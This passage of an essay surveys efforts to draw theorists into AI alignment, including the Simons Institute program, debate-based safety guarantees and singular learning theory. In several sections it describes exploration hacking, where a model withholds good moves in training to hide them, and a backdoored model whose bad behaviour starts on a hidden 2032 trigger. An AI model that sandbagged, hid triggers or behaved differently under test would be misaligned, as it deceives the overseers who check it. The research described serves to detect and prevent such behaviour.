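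The clearest lasting collaboration is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead drafters, was already there when the paper appeared and led the agency's Safeguarded AI program. Ammann later joined him. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), nineteen months after the Berkeley workshop, Dalrymple says a conversation with Ammann and the agency's technology chief led to the cancellation of a planned machine learning project. He had come to expect that general AI models would soon acquire many of the abilities the project was meant to develop. Ammann has since taken over as director. She and Dalrymple were in contact about the paper before the workshop, so the workshop probably didn't start their collaboration, though it may have strengthened it.

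The program's first applications under its new direction will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dickson's objection is weakest in these fields, because engineers can describe software and chips much more completely than they can describe people.

### Eighty people and four working groups

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried a larger version in Philadelphia on February 26, 2025. It invited researchers it already funded to work on the safety of learning systems. Most came from control theory, formal methods or the study of software-controlled machines, and specialists in machine learning theory and language models joined them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report that followed, lists about 80 people. They split into four working groups on defining safety, designing for it, analyzing it, and attacking and defending AI systems.

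The problem of defining safety shows why it can help to make people from different fields write together. For an engineer who designs flight controls, a system is safe if it stays within a set of permitted states. Machine learning researchers often call a system safe if small changes to its input don't cause errors. Other participants thought a system also had to explain itself to its users, so a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons would count as unsafe. The group couldn't reduce these to one definition and settled for three categories.

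The group on analysis raised a difficulty for Ammann's reply. If designers overestimate the worst case, they may make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, like a car that brakes for every shadow. Little of the report deals with capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, so it is closer to traditional safety engineering than to alignment.

It is harder to tell whether the report led to further joint work. The list of participants doesn't show who wrote which part, and some of them had collaborated before. Sayan Mitra and Corina Păsăreanu, for instance, had co-written a survey that the report cites. NSF was also paying for much of the guests' research before they met, so any later joint project might result more from its grants than from a day of discussion. Six NSF staff took part in the workshop, whose participants concluded that AI safety was especially suitable for government-funded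 academic research. They may well be right, but such a report leads most naturally to a new funding program, which wouldn't necessarily keep the same people working together.

The report provides some evidence that a position paper can be useful to people who didn't help write it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, none of whom was on the Philadelphia list, but the participants cited it as a survey of safety analysis. A single citation is weak evidence, though, and it doesn't show that anyone in Philadelphia took up the research.

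### Grants instead of a joint paper

By contrast, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held a large workshop on assurance and verification in San Francisco on May 17, 2026. It covered how outsiders can check claims about an AI system when its developer won't let them see the model. The workshop ran alongside a computer security conference and drew over 100 people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes the talks but doesn't mention a joint paper.

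An auditor who has tested one version of a model may want to know whether the company is running that version or a modified one. The auditor could run the approved model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But an honest company might fail this test, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Such proofs have taken vastly more computation than producing the answer, but Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers have been narrowing the gap.

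The organizers did want lasting results, and one of the goals in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* was to start new research and collaborations by introducing guests to possible partners and funders. They offered quick research grants, with applications due three weeks after the meeting. Proposing research and carrying it out takes more work than coauthoring some position papers, which may only require approving a few paragraphs. A collaboration that began at the workshop can't count as lasting until May 2027, but the organizers could already publish a list of the grants and identify those that went to people who met there.

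## The case for a long program at a theory institute: the Simons Institute

A theory institute can keep researchers from different fields working together for months, while a joint paper or a grant application may do so for a few weeks. People who favor this format think theorists seldom take up a subject because someone has told them it is important. In their view, theorists need to spend time on it until they find a question they like, among colleagues who will tell them when an idea is bad. Aaronson, for example, started working on alignment during a two-year leave at OpenAI.

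A long stay also addresses the complaint that two days is too short to start any research. But a professor who gives up a semester was probably already curious about alignment, so the selection effect may be stronger than at a short workshop.

### How a program works

The main example is the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley, which opened in 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation. It usually runs two semester-long programs at a time, on subjects proposed by researchers. In its latest call, the Simons Institute (2026) invited theoretical computer scientists and people in related fields to propose programs lasting a semester, a summer or a year, and, for the first time, short intensive programs during the semester.

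A small group of organizers runs each program, which typically has 60 to 70 long-term participants. Some are junior scientists on Simons-Berkeley fellowships. Others are "long-term visitors", who must be active researchers past the postdoctoral stage, according to the Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026* (2025). Each program opens with a "boot camp" of introductory lectures. Week-long workshops follow and bring in short-term visitors.

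These workshops are much more open than FAR.AI's. In spring 2025, people could register to attend in person or online. Seating was first come, first served, with an overflow room for latecomers, and the institute posted recordings about two weeks later.

### A week on language models in 2023

The institute held a workshop on large language models in August 2023, a year before it ran a full program on the subject. The schedule, which the blog Nuit Blanche (2023) reproduced, listed 24 full-length talks over five days. Judging by the titles, only about three concerned making models safe or hard to abuse. Carlini asked whether "aligned" models withstand adversarial inputs, Christiano spoke about formal explanations of what a neural network does, and Aaronson discussed watermarking. Other speakers covered subjects such as scaling, the nature of meaning, copyright law and robots.

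Several of the speakers had also been at the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco six months earlier, but they gave very different talks. Sutskever, who had asked the San Francisco audience to take artificial general intelligence seriously, talked in Berkeley about generalization, the ability of a trained model to do well on data it has not seen. Christiano, who had described how AI systems might take over, presented a problem about explanations. A theorist can work on that problem without believing that AI systems might take over. This makes alignment easier to enter, but it also lets people work on the mathematics for years without asking whether it would make any AI system safer.

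### The special year

The full program, a special year on "Large Language Models and Transformers", ran from fall 2024 to spring 2025. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The program began with lectures on the basics by Ankur Moitra of MIT, who covered the architecture of transformers in Class Central's *How Do Transformers Work?*, and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who looked at the models from the perspectives of physics, neuroscience and theory in *On large language models and transformers* (2024).

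IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, joined for the second half and shared the cost. It planned to send eight to ten researchers and students from Canadian universities as long-term visitors (IVADO, 2024).

Alignment had a fair share of the program as described. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* describes three sets of questions. The first is about what these models mean for theories of language, the brain and intelligence. The second treats transformers as a form of computation and includes ways to make training cheaper. The third covers alignment, along with security, fairness and the law.

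Alignment got less time in the schedule. Spring had three five-day workshops. The first, in February, was about language and the brain. The second, according to IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*, explored what might come after current models, such as new architectures and training that needs less data. Only the third, in April, was about safety. It made up a third of the spring's workshop days, but just one week of a program of about four months.

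The fall probably added a little on alignment. Class Central lists a 24-minute lecture, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, that Dawn Song of Berkeley gave at the institute on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright. But most of the year was about how language models work, and some was about improving them, so someone could have attended nearly all of it and left better prepared to improve AI systems than to control them.

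### Safety-Guaranteed LLMs

The safety workshop took place on April 14–18, 2025. Its organizers described its flavor as "futuristic" in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*. They hoped to compare theories of how to keep a superintelligent language model safe and aligned. One approach, which is Bayesian, has a system reason explicitly about its own uncertainty. Another starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards.

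The program had four organizers. Bengio was also IVADO's scientific director. Siva Reddy of McGill University and Sasha Rush of Cornell work on language models. Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley, a complexity theorist best known for work on quantum computing, was the only one whose main field was theory.

The organizers scheduled 23 talks, including a public lecture by Bengio on the dangers of AI agents. Each speaker had an hour, long enough to state a theorem and explain why it is true. Talks at the Singapore Alignment Workshop the following week were much shorter.

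| Main field in April 2025 | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI safety and alignment (11) | Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen, David Dalrymple, Roger Grosse, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Hilton, Geoffrey Irving, Ryan Lowe, Daniel Murfet, Ethan Perez, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Theoretical computer science and game theory (3) | Boaz Barak, Shafi Goldwasser, Georgios Piliouras |
| Machine learning, language and security (9) | Aaron Courville, Gauthier Gidel, Zico Kolter, Nikolay Malkin, Chris Pal, Aditi Raghunathan, Siva Reddy, Dawn Song, Dhanya Sridhar |

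Some of these people fit in more than one row. Barak was already at OpenAI as well as Harvard, and Murfet, who spoke about SLT, is a mathematician who had moved into alignment. Piliouras was probably already working with Irving on the debate paper they published that June. Goldwasser comes closest to the kind of theorist the format is meant to attract. She helped found the theory of interactive proofs, and she spoke about what AI safety can learn from cryptography.

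Three of the 23 speakers were theorists, which is not many for a theory institute. That would matter less if theorists were in the audience to learn from alignment researchers. But the speakers were also a familiar group. Six of them (Barak, Grosse, Hendrycks, Kolter, Perez and Steinhardt) had spoken at the San Francisco workshop in 2023, and another six were affiliated with IVADO.

### Irving: can debate give a guarantee?

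Irving, then chief scientist of UK AISI, asked whether scalable oversight could provide "asymptotic" safety guarantees. He co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which came out the next month and defines such a guarantee as an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The argument holds in the limit, once training has brought the system close to the best possible strategy.

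They have in mind a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue, a person judges, and the winner is rewarded. The debaters focus on one disputed step at a time so that the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. After a few more rounds, the dispute comes down to which version of a software library the company is running, which the judge can check without reading the program.

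A dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody will find it. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps. One step is wrong, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. If Bob has to name the bad step, he will usually guess wrong, and Alice will win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments with human debaters.

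Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true. In this case, he can say 99% for every step. Alice must pick a step and claim that his probability is too high or too low, but she doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she has no good choice. If the 100 steps are independent, Bob's probabilities imply that the whole argument has only a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being right. They prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses.

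This protection also makes the protocol reject some true arguments. Suppose Alice is honest, and her argument has 100 steps that are all true and all necessary. Bob can still give each step a 99% chance of being true, and the argument again looks more likely to fail than to hold. Each of his figures is wrong by so little that Alice gains almost nothing by challenging it. The method therefore works only for "stable" arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities. A programmer who runs many overlapping tests has a stable argument that the code works, because no single test matters much. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but if most of the useful arguments in some field are unstable, debate won't be much use there.

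The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and all three are coauthors of the July 2026 version. Alignment researchers hope to get this sort of help from theorists, although this case has no known connection with the Simons year.

Another obstacle, besides obfuscation, is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a winning move during training so that the training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, for example, to hide it from people. Training would then seem to have settled on the best strategy when it hadn't. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater doesn't start losing, that is some evidence that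 it wasn't holding back. They have several similar ideas but don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee. Their approach also requires human judges to be right often enough on the questions that reach them.

Even if all of this worked, debate would limit how often a system misbehaves but give little information about how bad the worst case is. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a system that takes 10,000 actions will make about ten mistakes. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a setting where ten mistakes would be tolerable. An AI system does research for 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then its developers reset the datacenter. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

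Irving was just as blunt in Berkeley, where he argued that current methods will probably fail because of obfuscated arguments and exploration hacking, according to Metacast's *Asymptotic Safety Guarantees Based On Scalable Oversight* (2025). He also thought that formally verifying a whole neural network was probably too difficult, and proposed combining theory with experiments instead. He said this would require new complexity theory and many more researchers, which made an institute full of complexity theorists a very good place to present the idea. Irving has since cofounded Resolution, the organization that Hoogland launched in Seoul, and is its chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours.

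### Hilton: how likely is a failure nobody has seen?

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano represented at the 2023 workshop. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, he explains that his talk, "Probabilistic Safety Guarantees Using Model Internals", was about low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something terrible when the event is too rare to show up in tests. Such a failure can become common if the model's circumstances change or if somebody searches for inputs that cause it.

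In *Low probability estimation*, a later talk on the same work given in October 2025, Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice that the details don't fit together. Someone who can look inside the model might instead find three neurons that each detect a different clue, such as the president's name, and see that the bad behavior starts when all three fire.

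Suppose each of the three neurons fires on one input in 1,000, independently of the others. All three then fire together on one input in a billion. A tester who tries 100,000 random inputs will see each neuron fire about 100 times but has only a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing the bad behavior. Multiplying the three rates gives the right answer without anyone having to find an input that triggers the behavior. If the neurons tend to fire together, however, the answer will be too low. Hilton's method therefore gives an estimate, which is weaker than the "guarantees" in his title.

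In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had tested whether this can work on real but tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They picked tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, treated each as a "catastrophe", and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They limited the methods they were comparing to 65,536 runs.

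The best method based on the model's internals splits the activity in its last layer into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This beat ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling did better still, even though it barely uses the model's internals. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the chosen token more likely, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces.

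Hilton still prefers methods that use a model's internals, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior, and finding one can be made almost impossible. Cryptographers have functions that are easy to compute and very hard to run backward, and a model could use one to detect its trigger. This is a good argument about the worst case, but it doesn't explain why a method that does worse than importance sampling on a four-layer model would do better on a large one.

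ARC seems to have taken the result seriously. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's new focus on beating random sampling, which it has since done in a simple case. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of a wide network's average output that are more accurate than sampling gives, without running the network. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. A trained network has structure that the method would first need to find, and people worried about AI in 2032 care about that structure. Other researchers have also taken up the original problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one that searches the model's internal activity instead of its text inputs.

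### One week in a year

These are serious problems, and a theorist could spend years on either. But most of the people who heard about them in Berkeley did so as audience members, during one week of a year devoted mainly to another subject.

This was certainly true of the largest group with a published head count. According to IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), the consortium sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend the week. It offered travel grants of 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop, with priority for doctoral students, postdocs and other early-career researchers. Applicants had to be at a Canadian university and work on language models or a related topic. The grants were therefore better suited to introducing language-model researchers to safety than to attracting people from more distant fields, such as graph theory.

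In comments IVADO published, some students and speakers praised the depth of the discussion and said they were struck by the need for safeguards that keep working after training. They also recalled that members of the public had interrupted a talk to demand an end to all AI development. The comments suggest the week went well, but IVADO doesn't say how many of the 32 went on to work on safety. Papers begun during the year would be better evidence. For these visitors, the format was closer to a longer Alignment Workshop than to a semester at an institute.

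The usual reply is that the other months were preparation, because theorists had to understand language models before they could do useful work on aligning them. This is convincing for Hilton's problem, since nobody can estimate probabilities from a model's internals without knowing what the internals are, and the boot camp was a sensible place to learn. It is less convincing for Irving's, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debaters as algorithms and human judgment as an oracle. A complexity theorist could begin with those definitions and never learn how a transformer works.

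The timing is harder to defend, because the safety workshop ended on April 18 and the program ended in May. A long-term participant who became interested in obfuscated arguments at the workshop had only a few weeks left at the institute with others who might want to work on them. Some potential collaborators had already gone, since junior fellows applied separately for the fall and spring (Irani 2023). If the organizers had held the same workshop in September, participants could have spent the year arguing about it. The special year is decent evidence that theorists will spend months on language models, but very weak evidence about whether they would do the same for alignment.

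### What the two institutes did next

IVADO moved quickly. In fall 2025, it followed the partnership with a semester of its own called "Autonomous LLM Agents: Risks and Scientific Challenges".

The Simons Institute went back to other subjects. *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2025* (Simons Institute, 2024) announced programs on linear algebra in complexity theory and on emerging computing technologies. *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026* (Kannan, 2025) lists only one program, on federated and collaborative learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data. The two programs for fall 2026 are on spectral theory and pseudorandomness. *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (Simons Institute, 2026) lists a program on symmetry in computation. None of these is about AI safety, although calls for semester fellows wouldn't necessarily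 mention a single workshop or a summer program.

Programs take a long time to arrange, so it would be unfair to read too much into the lack of a semester on alignment. Proposals due in June 2026 were for fall 2027 at the earliest. On a similar schedule, someone inspired by the April 2025 workshop probably couldn't have started a program before fall 2026. Still, the case for this format depends on theorists choosing their own questions, and researchers in the field propose the institute's programs. So far, either nobody has proposed a semester on alignment or the institute has preferred something else. The new short format might suit the subject better, since a few weeks devoted entirely to alignment would give it more time than it got in the special year.

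## Singular learning theory as a way in for mathematicians

An organizer can start from mathematics that theorists already know instead of waiting for them to find a question they like. People who favor this approach think mathematicians will join when a theory they can already work in bears on an alignment problem. A newcomer can then start work on a proof almost at once, without first accepting anyone's forecast about AI.

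The main test of this view is singular learning theory (SLT). Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) wrote in *Announcing Timaeus* that SLT can be a "natural bridge" between alignment and established subjects such as mathematics, physics and biology. They thought alignment was short of senior researchers and hoped to bring some in through concrete projects. *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 fall summit* (2023), an invitation to a conference in Oxford that autumn, welcomed people who doubted the arguments about AI risk but wanted to learn the theory.

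Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, became the leading example of this route into alignment. He trained in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, he recalled opening a book by Sumio Watanabe on using algebraic geometry in statistics, deciding it must be "some kind of crazy theory", and putting it away. He later went back to it.

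### Why counting parameters misleads

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (Carroll, 2023) illustrates this with data scattered around a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree 15 fits the points most closely, but after a penalty for its many parameters it scores 87.2 (lower is better). The quadratic has the best score, 62.8, just ahead of a straight line at 63.1.

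This penalty is based on the assumption that changing any parameter changes what the model does, which is often false for neural networks. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function the same. Models whose parameters can change in this way without changing the function are called singular, and other models are called regular.

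Statisticians could deal with the doubling and halving symmetry by discarding the redundant parameter. Murfet calls such symmetries boring. SLT is useful because the amount of freedom varies between solutions, so a single network can contain both simple and complex ones.

A network with two weights shows the difficulty. It multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant factor, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by K = w1²w2². The loss is lowest whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. At the center of the cross, changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it. In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll points out that the loss has no curvature there. If we counted only the directions in which the loss curves, this network would have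 no effective parameters, which is absurd.

By contrast, a regular model with two parameters, such as a straight line fitted to data, has only one setting with zero excess loss. With suitable scaling, the excess loss is K = w1² + w2², which is zero only when w1 and w2 are both zero.

Watanabe's measure of complexity depends on how fast the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings with K below a small number ε form a disk of area πε in the regular model and a thickened cross of area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) in the singular one. At ε = 0.0001, the disk fills about 0.008% of the square of possible settings and the cross about 5.6%.

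In general, the area or volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The disk has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because two lines meet at its center. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective parameter count. This count needn't be a whole number. A model with one parameter and K = w⁴ has λ = 1/4, or half an effective parameter.

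Real networks are much harder, but algebraic geometers have tools for them. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, under suitable conditions, one can change coordinates so that K looks locally like a product of powers. For the disk, the substitution w1 = u, w2 = uv turns K into u²(1 + v²). The second factor is never zero, so only u matters. A coordinate appearing as u^(2k) contributes (h + 1)/2k, where u^h is the factor by which the substitution rescales area. The smallest contribution is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For the disk, k and h are both 1, so λ = 1. The cross needs no substitution, so h = 0 and each weight contributes 1/2.

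Finding the right coordinates can be hard. Murfet joked to Filan that the traditional method took one PhD student per model. This difficulty also attracts people who like geometry. One of them is Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer who was lecturing on SLT by 2024. His *Singular learning theory* (2024) introduces SLT as an application of singularity theory, an existing branch of mathematics, to Bayesian statistics.

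### The free energy formula

Bayesian statistics gives every parameter setting a weight and revises the weights as data arrive. The more loss a setting has accumulated on the data, the lower its weight. The free energy F of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the most probable region has the lowest F. Watanabe proved that, as the amount of data grows,

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

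up to terms that stay bounded. Here n is the number of data points, and L is the average loss per data point at the best settings in the region. The learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m describe the shape of the loss around those settings.

The last two terms come from the shrinking volume. After n data points, a setting stays plausible roughly while its excess loss K is below 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume rule and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. For a regular model, this is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the polynomial example.

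Suppose the two small models fit equally well and n = 10,000, so log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22. The complexity penalty is 9.21 for the regular model and 4.61 − 2.22, or about 2.39, for the singular one. Each unit of free energy changes the odds by a factor of e, so the gap of 6.82 favors the singular model by about 900 to 1, although both have two parameters.

That figure leaves out the bounded terms. If the weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 before any data arrive, an exact calculation gives about 630 to 1. Filan pointed out in the interview that log log n grows so slowly that a constant could easily matter more. Murfet agreed that the constant had been significant in his group's experiments.

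The learning coefficient also affects error on new data. In the Bayesian setting, this error exceeds the lowest possible by about λ/n on average, so the singular model has half the excess error of the regular one. This could help explain why networks with huge numbers of parameters predict as well as they do. Carroll qualifies this explanation with "sort of" because people don't train networks by Bayesian methods.

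### When the preferred solution changes

Within one network, a simple solution may have a low λ and a more accurate one a higher λ. Suppose the more accurate solution's loss is 0.01 lower per data point and its λ is 5 higher. Over n data points, its advantage is 0.01n and its extra penalty is 5 log n. Ignoring smaller terms, the two are equal near n = 4,170.

| Data points | Advantage in loss | Extra complexity penalty | Preferred solution |
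|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | Simple, about 330 to 1 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | Accurate, about 1,700 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Accurate, overwhelmingly |

The loss term grows in proportion to n, and the penalty only in proportion to log n, so the more accurate solution is favored once n is large enough. The change is quick, and researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. But the average loss falls by only 0.01, so someone watching it could easily miss that the network had begun solving the problem in a different way.

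This matters for alignment because a developer who tests a model partway through training and expects the same behavior later assumes that the model will keep the same kind of solution. That assumption may fail after an abrupt change. For example, a model might begin to distinguish tests from real use, the problem Cotra raised in San Francisco.

Murfet also has a broader worry, taken from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Developers try to align models largely by adjusting what they train on, for instance by rewarding answers that people like. But some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain far more than others and may end up more deeply embedded in the model. If good behavior is a shallower pattern, it could break in unfamiliar situations while the model keeps its abilities. Murfet would like SLT to provide measurements that distinguish deep patterns from shallow ones. He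 told Filan that this was a motivating story without much support yet, and that researchers would first need to extend the theory.

A more immediate difficulty is that SLT describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings, whereas developers use stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. The n in Watanabe's formula is the number of data points, not training steps. A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* concedes in a reply that the link between the two kinds of transition is "not obvious".

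Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had reasonable doubts about SLT research, none of them about the theorems. In 2023 he gave $10,530 for a literature review proposed by Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former student of Murfet's. In a comment on the proposal, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, Gleave wrote that grand theories of deep learning appear now and again but rarely work out. SLT had also existed for decades before machine learning researchers took much notice. He thought better theory would probably help people build reliable systems but could also speed up AI development.

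### How the theory reached alignment

Murfet's own recruitment only partly supports the case for SLT. He and Susan Wei, a statistician in Melbourne, were already studying SLT when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student with a background in mathematics, emailed to ask how it might apply to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel wrote again, he replied that he didn't think SLT was useful for that.

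He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, thinking harder about the progress of AI, and talking with Farrugia-Roberts. He had always seen his mathematics as a small contribution to a long human effort to understand the world. That view became hard to hold once he believed that machines might soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity.

SLT gave Murfet something to contribute to alignment, but his reason for contributing was the prospect of powerful AI. He had known the theory for years without turning to alignment. A mathematician with the same skills who wasn't worried about powerful AI might have gone on studying singularities.

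By the summer of 2023, several people were working on the connection. Liam Carroll had written a master's thesis under Murfet in 2021 on phase transitions in neural networks, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Murfet had founded metauni, an online learning community whose seminars led to his first "SLT for Alignment Plan". Jesse Hoogland, who had studied theoretical physics, introduced the theory to alignment researchers with Gietelink Oldenziel in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland also described it to Filan in person.

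Three days before the summit began, Carroll started publishing a tutorial series with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its introduction, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023), warns that although the core theorems are proved, their application to alignment is "still speculative".

### Two weeks in Berkeley

The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit began on June 19, 2023. Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden, another theoretical physics graduate, organized it. Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctoral thesis on SLT, announced the program on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research center. Registration was free and open to anyone (Lin, 2023, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*). The first week had tutorials streamed from the institute, and the second had in-person research talks. Watanabe gave a keynote.

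The organizers, who later applied for research money on Manifund, reported there that about 140 people attended online and 40 in person. They didn't break these numbers down by field. The organizers and speakers came from algebraic geometry, statistics and theoretical physics, but the participants who wrote about the event afterwards were mostly already interested in alignment. One of them, Filan, took a week off to hear the lectures and says he can be heard on the recordings asking basic questions.

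The lectures taught people some mathematics. Leon Lang wrote a note on the zeta functions used to derive the free energy formula, based on a single slide. Alongside *DSLT*-style tutorials, there was also *A short 'derivation' of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula*, whose writer worked through a proof sketch from the lectures mainly to understand it. These are examples of people interested in alignment learning a mathematical theory, whereas the case for SLT predicts that the theory will bring mathematicians to alignment. The organizers wanted both, and without a list of participants it's impossible to say how many of the 40 were mathematicians new to alignment.

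Not everyone left the Berkeley meeting convinced. *My hopes for alignment* is by an attendee who had long thought mathematics was close to useless for alignment. An experiment by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob changed the attendee's mind, because some of SLT's predictions held closely in a small network trained to do modular addition.

The meeting seems to have been cheap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $20,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, for the "SLT Summit organizers". That is $500 per in-person attendee, less than half the figure for FAR.AI's New Orleans workshop. But the money was for general support, so it may have paid for other things, and the summit may have had other funding.

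The summit's organizers had come together, and had the basic idea, before it began. Lin's announcement, published two days before the start, promised an outline of a research agenda for alignment. Carroll had planned a post on the same subject, and *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* now refers readers to the agenda instead. The summit gave the team a deadline, a set of lectures and an audience. Gleave noticed an "explosion of interest" in SLT among alignment researchers around this time, but the LessWrong posts and Carroll's tutorials were also reaching the same people.

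### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), written to mark the end of the summit, set out the agenda. Mechanistic interpretability, the subject of Olah's talk in San Francisco, usually tries to explain a network after training. Developmental interpretability would study how the network's structure forms during training, one phase transition at a time, as biologists learn about an animal by studying its embryo.

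One of the agenda's two main examples was the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For instance, if a first name has appeared with a surname, an induction head can help the model repeat the surname when the first name comes up again. Researchers had found that these components form during a fairly short period of training. The other example was superposition in small artificial networks.

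Researchers would first detect such a change, using the learning coefficient among other measurements, and identify the weights involved. They would then work out what the new structure did and how it fitted into the rest of the network. This could at least show people who test or interpret models when and where to look. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous ability from forming, or stop training when they saw it begin.

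All this depends on a conjecture that most of the sudden changes in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. The argument for it is that the shape of the loss affects both a Bayesian learner and gradient descent. The agenda reports checking the details only for the small superposition networks, and it acknowledges that a training run resembles a single particle, which in physics has no phase transitions.

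They listed four ways the project might fail:

- Most important structures might form gradually, with no transition to find.
- Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could tell which ones mattered.
- Each transition might involve most of the network, so that explaining it would be as hard as explaining the whole.
- Researchers might understand the individual transitions but be unable to combine them into an account of the finished model.

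There was some evidence against the third possibility, because other researchers had found that networks can learn well even when training can change them in only a few directions. The first possibility was harder to dismiss. Van Wingerden and colleagues said the strongest criticism they knew of was doubt about how common phase transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment.

One reviewer of the agenda admired it but thought it emphasized phase transitions too much. The reviewer would have focused on generalization, since alignment requires good behavior to carry over to new situations whether or not it developed suddenly. The reviewer also identified two gaps in the theory. Exact Bayesian learning takes far too much computation, so SLT needs a version for gradient descent or some other practical method. It also needs to explain what is special about the networks people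 use, such as transformers. Both are good problems for a mathematician, and more promising for alignment than calculating λ for another small model.

The team planned to spend six months checking the basic ideas before building new tools. It would start with the superposition networks and induction heads, then look for transitions in other models, including ones trained on images and code. By the end, the team expected to know whether the approach was worth pursuing.

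## What grew out of the 2023 summit

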